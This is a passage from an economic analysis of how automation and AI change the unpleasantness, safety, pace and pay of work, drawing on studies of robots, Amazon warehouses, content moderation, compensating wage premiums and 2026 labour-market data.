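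The time a task takes also matters. An employer saves more by automating ten hours a week of interesting analysis than twenty minutes of a form that everyone hates. This could explain why so many start-ups target software developers' work, and why investment is so weakly related to what workers want automated.

Workers who hope to spend the saved time on better work are assuming that their employer will offer it. If a tool saves ten people a fifth of their time, the firm can give all ten more interesting work or employ only eight. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, workers were somewhat less willing to hand over tasks when they worried about losing their jobs.

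### Junior drudgery as payment for training

Dull tasks early in a career are a special case because they help pay for training. Suppose a new lawyer's document review is worth $90,000 a year to a law firm, supervising her as she learns costs $20,000, and the firm pays her $70,000. If software can do the same review for $50,000, her work is worth only that much, and the firm can afford to pay her just $30,000 after the cost of supervision.

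The firm could pay her more now and recover the money once she is experienced, but she might leave for a rival first. In several economists' models, problems of this kind lead employers to train too few people once they automate junior work. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that the economy's long-run output can fall even without such problems, in a market where workers can borrow freely and every job pays what the work is worth.

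In their model, people work for two periods, first young and then old. They can enter a sector with a career ladder, where doing junior tasks when young qualifies them for senior tasks later. Or they can enter a sector where experience makes no difference and pay stays the same. Output in the career-ladder sector is

output = S^α × (J + k)^(1 − α)

where S is senior work, J is junior work done by people and k is junior work done by machines. The number α is above one half, which ensures that senior work pays better. Because machines and juniors are interchangeable, juniors can't earn more than a machine costs for the same work.

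Consider someone who could earn $30,000 a year in the first half of a career-ladder job and $60,000 in the second, or $42,000 throughout in the other sector. Suppose interest rates make $1.50 in the second half worth $1 in the first. Then both choices are worth $70,000, counting one year from each half:

- **Career ladder:** $30,000 + $60,000 / 1.5 = $70,000
- **Level pay:** $42,000 + $42,000 / 1.5 = $70,000

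This person is indifferent between the two because the career ladder pays $3,000 a year more on average, which makes up for having to wait for the money.

Now suppose a machine can do junior work for 3% less than juniors charge. Junior pay falls by $900, to $29,100. Firms save very little overall, and competition shifts the lost junior pay to seniors, whose pay rises to about $60,900 (taking α as two thirds). Average pay over the career barely changes, but more of it comes late, so the career is now worth only about $69,700. The person takes the level-pay job and produces $3,000 a year less on average. As more people do this, the economy runs short of experienced workers and its output falls, even though its technology has improved.

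The example holds the interest rate fixed. In the full model it adjusts, but the result survives.

This result holds only if the saving is small. If the machine halved the cost of junior work, junior pay would fall to $15,000, but senior pay would rise to about $85,000 and the career would be worth about $71,600. Asriyan and colleagues prove that automation always raises output if it is productive enough. The result also requires that junior work be the way people qualify for senior work, that the two kinds of work complement each other, and that automation fall mainly on junior work. Automating senior tasks has the opposite effect, because it brings earnings forward and draws people into the career. The result still holds if careers have more than two stages or if people can't borrow as much as they like.

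The damage would be easy to miss at first, because output rises when firms adopt the machine. The economy still has all the seniors who trained before it arrived, and they get higher pay without having worked for the lower junior pay. Later generations on the career ladder are worse off. In the model, any policy that prevented the later fall in output would hurt somebody, such as the current seniors.

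Supporting evidence comes from US industries where robots mainly replaced junior tasks. In those industries, employment fell more, the workforce grew older, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. However, when Asriyan and colleagues fitted the model to the US economy, realistic savings from robots raised total output, but people leaving the labour force cancelled nearly all the growth in GDP. The outright fall in output therefore remains a theoretical possibility, and nobody has yet shown it happening with AI. In Anthropic's survey, over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

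The model assumes people care only about what they can buy, so it leaves out the value of escaping dull work, which could change the outcome. In the example, the career loses only about $300 of its value, and a young lawyer might give up more than that to stop reading documents all day. But she gains only if the software takes the dull tasks and leaves her with better ones that still teach her the job. In the model, however, the juniors who remain do the same work as before for less money.

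## How machines have changed danger, pace and meaning at work

A machine can lower a workplace's injury rate without making anyone's job safer. Suppose 20 of a plant's 100 workers feed a metal press and suffer 15 injuries a year per 100 workers, while the other 80 suffer 5 per 100. The plant's average is 7. If robots replace the 20 press workers, the average falls to 5, but the remaining workers face the same risks as before. People's work becomes less disagreeable only if machines take bad tasks out of their jobs, or if they move into better jobs.

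### Injuries in factories

In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) studied about 446,000 yearly injury reports from US workplaces between 2005 and 2011. They didn't know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated each local area's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry used nationally. Whatever led American firms to buy robots might also have affected injuries, so the researchers used robot adoption in the same industries in nine European countries to predict adoption in the United States.

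Areas with one standard deviation more exposure to robots (1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers) had 1.17 fewer workplace injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. The reduction was 28% in manufacturing, but there was no clear change in transport, retail and wholesale, or services. The areas that later gained more robots hadn't seen injuries fall faster in the late 1990s, so the robots probably caused some of the improvement.

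Subtracting the study's figures from one another gives the change for each kind of injury:

| Result of the injury | Average per 100 workers | Change with more robots |
|---|---|---|
| Days off work | 2.15 | +0.13 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Lighter duties or a transfer, but no days off | 2.04 | −0.97 |
| Neither | 2.95 | −0.33 |
| All injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 |

Most of the fall in injuries was in those that put people on lighter duties or moved them to another job. Injuries that kept people off work showed no sign of falling, although Gihleb and colleagues note that firms may report days off unreliably.

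The actual effect was smaller than these figures because robot numbers rose by only 0.37 per 1,000 workers over the period. That increase was enough to prevent about 0.33 injuries per 100 workers, or 5% of the average. The records also overrepresent larger workplaces in hazardous industries.

Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 people in Germany between 1994 and 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure reduced the chance of reporting a disability by 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 6.4%, and the chance of having a very physically demanding job by 0.8 points, from an average of 21%. Because the study followed the same people over time, its health result is less likely to reflect injured workers leaving their jobs. But the study rated physical demands by occupation, so it captured moves to lighter occupations but not changes within an occupation.

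Marco De Simone and colleagues studied 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries between 2011 and 2019. They found that a 10% increase in robots was associated with about 2% fewer injuries, according to a summary of their working paper by ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank. But Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* limits the finding to those economies.

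*Robots as Guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) credits robots with sharp reductions in accidents and deaths in China. According to VoxDev, workplace accidents there fell by about 82% between 2013 and 2019, while the number of industrial robots rose almost sixfold. But China still had fewer than a million robots for hundreds of millions of workers, so robots are unlikely to explain most of the fall.

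Robots also injure people, though apparently not often. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) puts the cost of claims for these injuries at $8.3 million over two decades, or about $415,000 a year statewide. About three-quarters of the claims involved robotic arms that shared a workspace with people. The cost could grow because many newer robots work among people instead of behind a fence.

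### Harm outside the factory

The same American areas that had fewer injuries had more deaths from drugs and alcohol. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure raised these deaths by 10.5% and the number of days residents felt their mental health was poor by 15%. They estimate that the robots firms actually added raised the two measures by about 3% and 4%, respectively. Suicides didn't clearly change.

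The paper gives an average of 391 of these deaths per 100,000 inhabitants. That would be nearly half of all American deaths, so the absolute numbers can't be right as stated. An error in the units would not affect the percentages.

These results cover everyone in an area, including people who had lost their jobs or never worked in a factory. Gihleb and colleagues think economic insecurity is the likely cause, since robots also reduced local employment and wages. They found no clear harm to mental health in Germany, where growth in service jobs made up for lost factory jobs and most existing factory workers kept their jobs. Their explanation is plausible but unsettled, because Abeliansky and Beulmann used the same German survey with a different method and found that robots did worsen mental health. Still, the American results suggest that some people can gain a safer job while their neighbours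 bear much of the harm.

### Amazon's faster warehouses

Amazon has over a million warehouse robots and more than 1.5 million employees. Most of the robots carry shelves of goods to workers, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). This saves workers a lot of walking and lifting, but people still do much of the picking.

A study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025). They counted an injury as severe if it made someone miss work, as a broken bone or a bad fall might. Non-severe injuries included sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often put people on lighter duties.

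This is almost the reverse of the American factory results, in which the injuries that led to lighter duties fell most. A likely reason is that a robotic arm that loads a press takes over the repetitive handling, while a robot that brings shelves to a person takes over the walking between items and leaves the repetitive handling to the person.

Warehouse robots can make handling items much more intense. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, cited in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2020), found that Amazon expected workers in traditional warehouses to handle about 100 items an hour. In robotic warehouses the target could reach 400, or one item every nine seconds.

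Suppose that grabbing and scanning an item takes 8 seconds. In a traditional warehouse, the worker also spends 28 seconds per item walking and searching, which is tiring but rests the arms. In a robotic warehouse, the worker has only one second between items, and so makes 4,000 reaches in a ten-hour shift instead of 1,000. Even if better equipment halved the risk of injury from each reach, the worker's total risk would double.

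Employers set the target of 400, which the robots do not require. Higher targets get more work out of each hour of wages. Burtch and colleagues found that non-severe injuries rose most at busy times, such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. Because the robots are there all year, this suggests that pace is part of the cause. A US Senate HELP Committee investigation concluded that Amazon's leaders had redirected an internal safety project towards "maximizing productivity without increasing injuries".

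Amazon and its critics disagree about whether robotic warehouses are more dangerous, partly because they count different injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* reports that, according to the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at other sites. Reveal's investigation, which the AI Incident Database quotes, counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or job restrictions. The coalition's definition was similarly broad.

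Under a definition like that, the total can rise even as severe injuries become rarer. If a traditional warehouse had three severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the changes Burtch and colleagues found would reduce the severe injuries to 1.8 and raise the non-severe ones to 5.3, increasing the total from 6 to 7.1.

Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had a lower overall injury rate, and a lower rate of injuries causing lost time, than its other sites. It also says that across the company the overall rate has fallen by 43% since 2019 and the lost-time rate by 70%. The company-wide figures can't isolate the effect of robots, and they start from a bad year, since Reveal found that Amazon's injury rate had risen in each of the four years to 2019.

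Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on the employer. A worker with a strained wrist who would otherwise miss a week can keep working if the manager finds light work. If robotic warehouses have more light work, some of the apparent shift from severe to minor injuries may come from managers reassigning injured workers rather than from injuries becoming less serious.

Even so, many workers seem to prefer the robotic sites. Burtch and colleagues read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, who called the work at these sites "not physically exhausting" and better than in the older warehouses. But they also described targets two to three times as high, and work so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out". IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) summarizes the posts as describing work that was physically easier but more mentally draining.

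That exchange fits the survey by Maestas and colleagues, in which American workers would give up much more pay to avoid heavy physical work than to avoid a fast pace. But tripling the number of items per hour is probably a bigger change than the respondents had in mind.

### Meaning and autonomy

Antón and colleagues found that work also became more intense in European regions that gained more robots, while the physical environment didn't clearly improve. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (2023), Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev asked whether the remaining work also felt less worthwhile. They combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on robot growth in 14 industries. Like Gihleb and colleagues, they used robot adoption in other countries to separate the effect of robots from local causes.

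Doubling an industry's robot growth reduced workers' sense that their work was meaningful by 0.9% and their autonomy (their say over the order, method and speed of their tasks) by 1%. The effects on feeling competent and on relations with colleagues were smaller and less certain. The researchers scored each outcome on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A 1% fall is therefore half a point, or a twentieth of a standard deviation, which few individuals would notice.

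The larger numbers in the study are probably too high. Nikolova and colleagues estimate that if food and drink makers went from 74 robots per 10,000 workers to the car industry's 629, meaning would fall by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%. They got these figures by multiplying the effect of a 1% increase by 750. But they had measured robot growth on a scale where each doubling has about the same effect, and going from 74 to 629 takes only about three doublings, so each loss would be nearer 3%. The same problem affects the estimate in Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* that the average worker lost 3.4% of their work's meaning between 2005 and 2020. Robot use rose almost fivefold in that time, a little over two doublings, so about 2% is more likely.

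The loss of meaning was similar for workers of all skill levels. Only people with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, and the loss was greater among the less educated. People in the same industries who worked with computers lost none, perhaps because many of them programmed or supervised the robots.

Each survey round covered different people, so the surveys can't show how any one person's job changed. The 2021 round took place by telephone during the pandemic and reached far more graduates than the earlier ones. The robot figures describe whole industries, so an office manager at a car maker counts as highly exposed. This could hide larger losses among people who work beside the machines.

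Some of the unhappiness may come from workers' fear that machines will take over their tasks. In a Norwegian study that Nikolova and colleagues cite, 40% of workers had this fear. Robots arriving in the local labour market increased the fear, which reduced job satisfaction, mostly among low-skilled workers.

### AI and health

Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella, who also worked on the factory study, later studied AI's effects on workers with other colleagues, again using surveys that followed German workers over time. The Star's *It's still 'too soon' to say how AI will affect jobs* (2025) reports that they found little evidence of harm to mental health or job satisfaction on average. Physical health improved modestly among workers exposed to AI, especially those without a degree. The researchers thought this was probably because some of these occupations had become less physically demanding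 and less risky.

The data covered 2000 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Germany also had relatively strong labour protections and was slower than some countries to adopt AI. The study therefore offers some reassurance about earlier AI, but it can't rule out harm from chatbots and AI agents.

Newer surveys give mixed results. In a 2026 survey of employed Americans, *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* found that people who used AI for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with life. After adjusting for occupation type, remote working and other differences, a one standard deviation increase in use was associated with a 0.11 standard deviation increase in satisfaction, roughly the difference between the 50th and 54th percentiles. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* surveyed more than 8,000 employees in the European Union and linked AI at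 work to slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security.

The American survey counted the tasks people used AI for, while the European measure also covered software that allocates work and tracks employees. The findings on robots and autonomy suggest that people may like tools they control but dislike software that manages them. But neither survey shows cause and effect, and people with better jobs may have more freedom to use AI.

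### The disagreeable work that AI creates

People who label data tell an AI system what is in a picture, or which of two answers is better, and the system learns from their judgements. Much of this work is dull, and some is distressing because software that filters out abuse has to learn from labelled examples of it.

In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI through an outsourcing company. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. In September 2025, the *Guardian* reported that people in the United States who rated answers from Google's AI for a contractor earned more, starting at $16 an hour. They complained of unclear instructions and of time limits that had fallen from about half an hour per task to 15 minutes or less. As in Amazon's warehouses, the job was unpleasant partly because of the pace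 the employer set.

Content moderation shows that an office job can cause serious injury. Moderators review posts that may break a platform's rules, including videos of murder and child abuse. By late 2024, more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to evidence in their lawsuit against Facebook's owner and its contractors. People who sue are more likely than others to have been harmed, so the number doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators.

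AI is now replacing some content moderators. In July 2025, TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to cut about 150 jobs and give the work to AI and outside contractors. TikTok said automated systems already took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. The strikers were defending jobs that most people would avoid, presumably because they expected to be worse off without them. Moving the remaining reviews to contractors may also leave people with less protection watching the same videos.

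When software screens out disturbing videos, the benefit to the moderators who stay depends on how many colleagues the company keeps. Suppose the software screens out 80% of these videos. If the company keeps all its moderators, each one sees 80% fewer. If it dismisses 80% of them, far fewer people do distressing work, which is a real gain, but each remaining moderator sees as many disturbing videos as before.

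### Who gets the better tasks

Machines also create work for the people who run and repair them, and this work can be better than the work it replaces. Nikolova and colleagues describe a study by Barrett and colleagues of a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to store and dispense drugs. Pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. Technicians gained skill and status, because the robot often jammed and only they had permission to fix it. But the assistants, who had needed to know where every medicine belonged, were left loading packets into the machine and following its directions, even though some of them also knew how to repair it.

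The assistants' new job was duller because of a rule about who could touch the robot. The hospital could have trained them to clear jams and shared the loading among more people. Amazon could also rotate people between tasks and set lower targets, but it would lose some of the savings that made the robots attractive.

Heavy and dangerous work has become less common where robots arrived, mainly in manufacturing and for people who kept their jobs or moved to lighter ones. The harms have fallen more on people who feed machines, work at a pace set by their employer's software, or lose their jobs. People who direct or repair the machines have often benefited. The losses of meaning and autonomy are small on average, and the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence that robots reduced factory injuries.

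Safety gains from machines can be hard to see across a whole workforce. Germany uses more robots per worker than most countries, but *Perceived health risks from paid work in Germany in 2014/2015 and 2024* (Beese, Müters and colleagues, 2026) found that in both periods about a quarter of workers there thought their job posed a high or very high risk to their health. The proportion had risen among women and was highest among men with few qualifications.

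## How automation changes the extra pay for disagreeable work

When a machine makes a job lighter or safer, the employer has less unpleasantness to compensate for and can pay less extra. Automation can therefore improve a job while lowering its pay. It can also raise the extra pay for disagreeable work while the people who do that work get poorer.

Both results are possible because someone in a disagreeable job earns the pay of a pleasant job plus the premium, and automation can change either part.

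### Four ways the premium can move

In the earlier example of Rosen's model, workers' distaste for disagreeable jobs ran evenly from $0 to $20,000 a year, 30% of jobs were disagreeable, and the premium was $6,000. When distaste runs evenly from zero, the rule is

premium = share of jobs that are disagreeable × highest distaste

Suppose pleasant jobs pay $50,000 and disagreeable ones pay $56,000, a premium of $6,000. Machines then take over two-thirds of the disagreeable jobs, and everyone who loses one finds a pleasant job. Only 10% of jobs are now disagreeable. Employers can fill them with the tenth of workers who mind the work least, so the premium falls to $2,000, even though the work is as disagreeable as before.

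When the premium falls, the workers who mind the work least lose the most. A refuse collector with a distaste of $1,000 stays in the job and loses the full $4,000. One with a distaste of $5,000 moves to a pleasant job and loses only $1,000, because the old premium of $6,000 exceeded the distaste by only that much. The lower premium also weakens the case for automating the remaining jobs, since a robot now has to cost less than $52,000 instead of $56,000 to be cheaper than a worker. But the remaining jobs may be the most unpleasant ones. If they were twice as unpleasant as the old average, the premium would be $4,000 instead of $2,000.

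If machines made the disagreeable jobs half as unpleasant without replacing anyone, distaste would range from $0 to $10,000 and the premium would fall to $3,000. The average gain to workers in these jobs, which is the premium minus their distaste, would fall from $3,000 to $1,500. Pay would fall by the amount the marginal worker values the improvement, so anyone who values it less would lose. American workers who already did intense physical work put no detectable value on sitting down, so they could easily lose from a machine that did their lifting.

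The employer can recover the $3,000 without cutting anyone's wages. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that American hourly earnings rose 3.0% in the year to November 2026, while inflation was near 4%. At that rate of inflation, a pay freeze would recover the $3,000 in real terms in less than a year and a half. But if the employer had never paid a premium, as Mill thought was usual for the worst jobs, there would be nothing to take back and the workers would keep the whole improvement.

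Language models have made more progress with pleasant jobs than with disagreeable ones. Suppose 70 of every 100 jobs are pleasant, and AI removes pleasant jobs until 60% of the remaining jobs are disagreeable. This could happen if AI removes 50 pleasant jobs, or if it removes 30 while employers create 30 new disagreeable ones. If the people still working have the same mix of tastes as before, the extra pay for disagreeable work doubles to $12,000.

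But people who have lost pleasant jobs will compete for those that remain. If this lowers the pay of pleasant jobs from $50,000 to $40,000, disagreeable work pays $52,000, down from $56,000. All workers are then worse off, even though the premium has risen from $6,000 to $12,000. With that premium, existing refuse collectors would gain only if pleasant jobs still paid more than $44,000.

That $12,000 premium exists only because workers can choose a pleasant job instead. Suppose pleasant jobs still pay $50,000 but are so scarce that many people's only alternative to disagreeable work is no job, which is worth $38,000 a year to them. An employer that needs to attract people with a distaste of up to $12,000 has to pay $38,000 plus $12,000, or $50,000. Pleasant jobs pay the same, so the premium is zero. If being out of work were worth less than $38,000, the premium would be negative, as in the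 earlier example of unemployment.

| What changes | Premium | Pleasant job pays | Disagreeable job pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6,000 | $50,000 | $56,000 |
| Machines take most disagreeable jobs | $2,000 | $50,000 | $52,000 |
| Machines make disagreeable jobs half as bad | $3,000 | $50,000 | $53,000 |
| AI takes pleasant jobs and their pay falls | $12,000 | $40,000 | $52,000 |
| Pleasant jobs are scarce and the alternative is no job | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

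Disagreeable work pays $52,000 both when machines take most of the disagreeable jobs and when AI takes the pleasant ones. So if refuse collectors earn less than they used to, one can't tell what has happened to the premium without also knowing what similar people earn in pleasant jobs.

### When machines change the skill a job needs

These examples hold skill constant, but automation often changes how much skill a job takes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks the machine takes over. If it does the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones, fewer people qualify for the job, and pay rises. If it does the hard tasks, more people can do what is left, and pay falls as they enter.

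Their main example compares bookkeepers with inventory clerks after computers took over routine work in both jobs. Bookkeepers lost simple recording tasks and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost much of the checking and calculating that had required training, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
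| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Adjusted for inflation, bookkeepers' pay rose 39% and inventory clerks' pay fell 13%. Inventory clerks went from earning $1.23 an hour more than bookkeepers to earning $5.74 less.

Autor and Thompson didn't measure working conditions. But a job with more stocking and less judgement is probably less pleasant, and its pay fell. Bookkeepers probably lost some of their dullest tasks, and their pay rose a lot. If skill stays the same, Smith's theory predicts that pay should rise when a job becomes less pleasant and fall when it becomes more pleasant. The changes in skill evidently affected pay more than the changes in pleasantness did, which isn't surprising when the premium for heavy work is at most about 12% of pay.

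To see whether the pattern held more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They scored the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words describing it were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%, and its employment tended to fall. But changes in expertise explained only about 4% of the differences in pay growth left after accounting for the broad type of work and the number of tasks. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the change in pay came from different people entering the job.

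Taxi driving shows how automation could affect pay for manual work. Taxi drivers once had to know their city's streets, but satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says this led to lower wages and many more drivers. Wages could have fallen this way even if driving was no more or less pleasant than before.

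Cleaning requires little expertise. Janitors' tasks scored more than one standard deviation below the average for expertise, and most adults can already do them, so technology that makes cleaning simpler would attract few new applicants. Cleaners' pay depends more on how many people need a job and can't get a better one.

Miners may be paid extra for disagreeable work. Their work scored lower on expertise than that of farmers who own or rent their land, yet miners earned about 8% more an hour. Autor and Thompson quote Smith's passage on dirt and danger to explain the exception. Comparing one pair of occupations can't establish a premium, especially as unions and remote locations could also raise miners' pay.

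The closest evidence on AI is a simulation in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026). Althoff and Reichardt used language models to rate how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task, then estimated how American workers would change jobs in response. In the simulation, administrative work shrank sharply, while construction and manufacturing became more important. The occupations that gained the most jobs were often those whose pay fell most relative to other occupations, because AI had made them easier to enter.

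This is a reason not to expect the $12,000 premium in the example. If AI takes office jobs and also guides novices through plumbing repairs, employers may find it easy to fill manual jobs without raising pay. Average wages still rose by 28% in the simulation's middle scenario, so workers could earn more than before even if they fell behind others. But that rise shrank to 0.3% when Althoff and Reichardt included the cost of learning to use AI, which they estimated to be highest for less skilled workers.

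### When people expect a job to disappear

A job can start paying more because workers think a machine will soon take it. Smith listed irregular employment among the drawbacks that higher wages make up for, and the risk that an occupation will collapse is a similar drawback.

Suppose a young truck driver thinks there is a one-in-four chance that self-driving trucks will leave her earning $20,000 a year less than people in another trade during the second half of her career. Her expected loss is $5,000 a year, so if we ignore interest, driving has to pay about $5,000 a year more than the other trade in the first half of her career to attract her. A 60-year-old driver who will retire before self-driving trucks arrive can collect the extra pay without the risk.

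*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) is named after this extra pay. Its model predicts that a threatened occupation will pay more before the machine arrives, while its workforce shrinks and grows older. Once the machine arrives, pay should fall sharply.

They tested this on American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. The country had about 10,000 registered motor trucks in 1910 and just over a million in 1920. Teamsters' pay rose 8.1% relative to similar trades between 1913–1916 and 1919, a result on the edge of statistical significance. It then fell 19.8% in one year. The number of teamsters fell from 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920 and 178,000 in 1930.

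The ages of the men who became teamsters are more informative. Men who were 20 in 1910 took up the job over the next decade at about two-thirds the rate of the decade before. The oldest workers became more likely to take it up, even though it was physically hard. A simple decline in demand for teamsters wouldn't explain that increase.

The pay figures are weaker evidence because they are union rates from five cities, and the First World War could have raised demand for haulage. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that railway freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, which makes a wartime haulage boom a less likely explanation. In their model, pay stays lower in the long run partly because employers need fewer workers and can fill the jobs with people who mind them less, which is also why the premium fell to $2,000 in the example. The teamsters' records can't show how much of the actual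 fall in pay came from this and how much from men who had nowhere better to go.

The same pattern appears in recent data, but it is small. The researchers used well-known estimates, first released in 2013, of how likely computers were to eliminate each occupation. Between 2005 and 2019, weekly earnings grew about 5% more in an occupation rated certain to be eliminated than in one rated completely safe. Among occupations that were still growing up to 2013, the difference was about 3%.

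Cavounidis and colleagues began the project because of self-driving trucks. Between the mid-2000s and 2015 to 2018, men aged 30 to 45 became much less likely to take up truck driving relative to similar occupations, while many groups of older men became more likely to. The researchers left out their evidence about drivers' pay because they thought it was weak enough to mislead readers.

A rise in truckers' pay is therefore poor evidence that the job is secure, or that people dislike it more than before. Higher pay could also help bring about the automation that young drivers fear, because it gives haulage firms more reason to buy self-driving trucks. The same reasoning applies to office work. If graduates avoid accounting because they expect AI to take it over, accountants' pay may rise for a while. The extra pay for disagreeable work would then look smaller, even if nothing about refuse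 collection had changed.

### Manual and care work in 2026

U.S. employment has moved in the direction of the example in which AI takes pleasant jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from pre-pandemic growth. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

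AI may not be the only cause. The report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. Still, output in the main white-collar industries kept growing as their employment shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). That is consistent with software doing more of the work, but doesn't prove it.

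Whatever the cause, the shift is too small to have changed the premium much. The report counts about 32 million white-collar jobs, and the country has roughly 160 million jobs in total, so the white-collar share has fallen from about 21% to 20%. Even if every other job were disagreeable, the disagreeable share would have risen by only one percentage point. That increase would add $200 a year to the premium in the example.

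White-collar hiring may also be recovering. Professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the country added in October (Marketplace, *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround*, 2026). Finance and professional services also led that month's job openings (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026).

Workers without degrees have still done fairly well. The gap between their unemployment rate and that of graduates has narrowed, according to a Burning Glass analysis cited in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026). Baker (2026) sees some evidence in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report* that pay growth is speeding up, especially for low-wage workers, but only limited evidence that AI has affected the labour market. Average pay is rising more slowly than prices, so low-paid workers could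 be catching up with everyone else without being able to buy much more.

Immigration is a more likely reason for this than AI. Levanon (2026), the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, lists a shortage of blue-collar labour and a major effect from immigration policy among the main features of the job market, and Baker describes net immigration as close to zero. Suppose five of every 100 workers in the example leave the country, and they are the five who would have accepted the smallest premium for disagreeable work. If employers still have 30 disagreeable jobs to fill, they must attract people with a distaste of up to $7,000. The premium rises by $1,000, five times the increase caused by the loss of white-collar jobs.

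Employers can avoid paying more if they have a machine that can do the work, as tomato growers did when the Bracero programme ended. Care homes and cleaning firms have no comparable machines yet, so they may have to raise pay or employ fewer workers than they want.

Low-wage work isn't the same as disagreeable work, though, and high pay in a manual job isn't necessarily a premium for disagreeableness. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, median annual pay in May 2024 was about $62,000 for electricians, $57,000 for heavy-truck drivers and $35,000 for home health and personal care aides. Lifting and washing a sick person is hardly more agreeable than wiring a house, but electricians earn more, largely because their trade takes years to learn and usually requires a licence. Even so, CEW Georgetown's *Where Does Economic Opportunity Lie for Blue-Collar Workers?* reports that only the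 best-paid electricians and plumbers earn the six-figure salaries that appear in headlines.

Licences and training also affect where displaced office workers can go. The McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about one in seven workers who have to leave declining occupations could move into a growing one with little or no retraining. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential. If AI displaced many clerks, they would probably compete first for cleaning, warehouse and basic care jobs, where pay is already low, and much later for electricians' jobs.

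The teamsters are a partial precedent. Among those who left the job during the 1920s, older men were less likely than younger ones to get the new jobs that the technology created, and more likely to become general labourers. Of the men aged 26 to 35 at the end of the decade, 13% became truck or tractor drivers and 15% became general labourers. Of those aged 56 to 65, 5% became drivers and a quarter became labourers.

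So far there is little sign of a similar movement out of American offices. The Burning Glass report says most of the missing white-collar workers were never hired. This matters most to young graduates, whose unemployment Levanon describes as high. A graduate who can't find an office job may take warehouse work even without extra pay, because the alternative is no job. But overall unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, so most people who refuse a disagreeable job still have a reasonable chance of finding something else.

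### Why richer workers ask for more

The premium for disagreeable work rises as workers get richer, because an extra $4,000 matters less to someone who earns $80,000 than to someone who earns $40,000. If each would take a dirty job only for 10% more pay, the poorer worker would ask for $4,000 and the richer one for $8,000. Richer workers also ask for more to do a job that might kill them, because they have a more comfortable life to lose.

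Economists measure this effect with an *income elasticity*, the percentage by which the price of bearing a risk rises when income rises by 1%. Most estimates concern the value of a statistical life. W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman compared published studies in 2017 and estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and slightly above 1 in other countries. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated 1.5 to 1.7 from American wages and workplace deaths between 1940 and 1980.

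The difference matters as incomes grow, because doubling incomes multiplies the premium by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. The table applies this formula to a logger's premium of $13,055 a year, the amount implied by the government's value of a statistical life.

| Income elasticity | Logger's premium after incomes double | Premium as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $19,800 | Falls by about a quarter |
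| 1.0 | $26,100 | Stays the same |
| 1.6 | $39,600 | Rises by about half |

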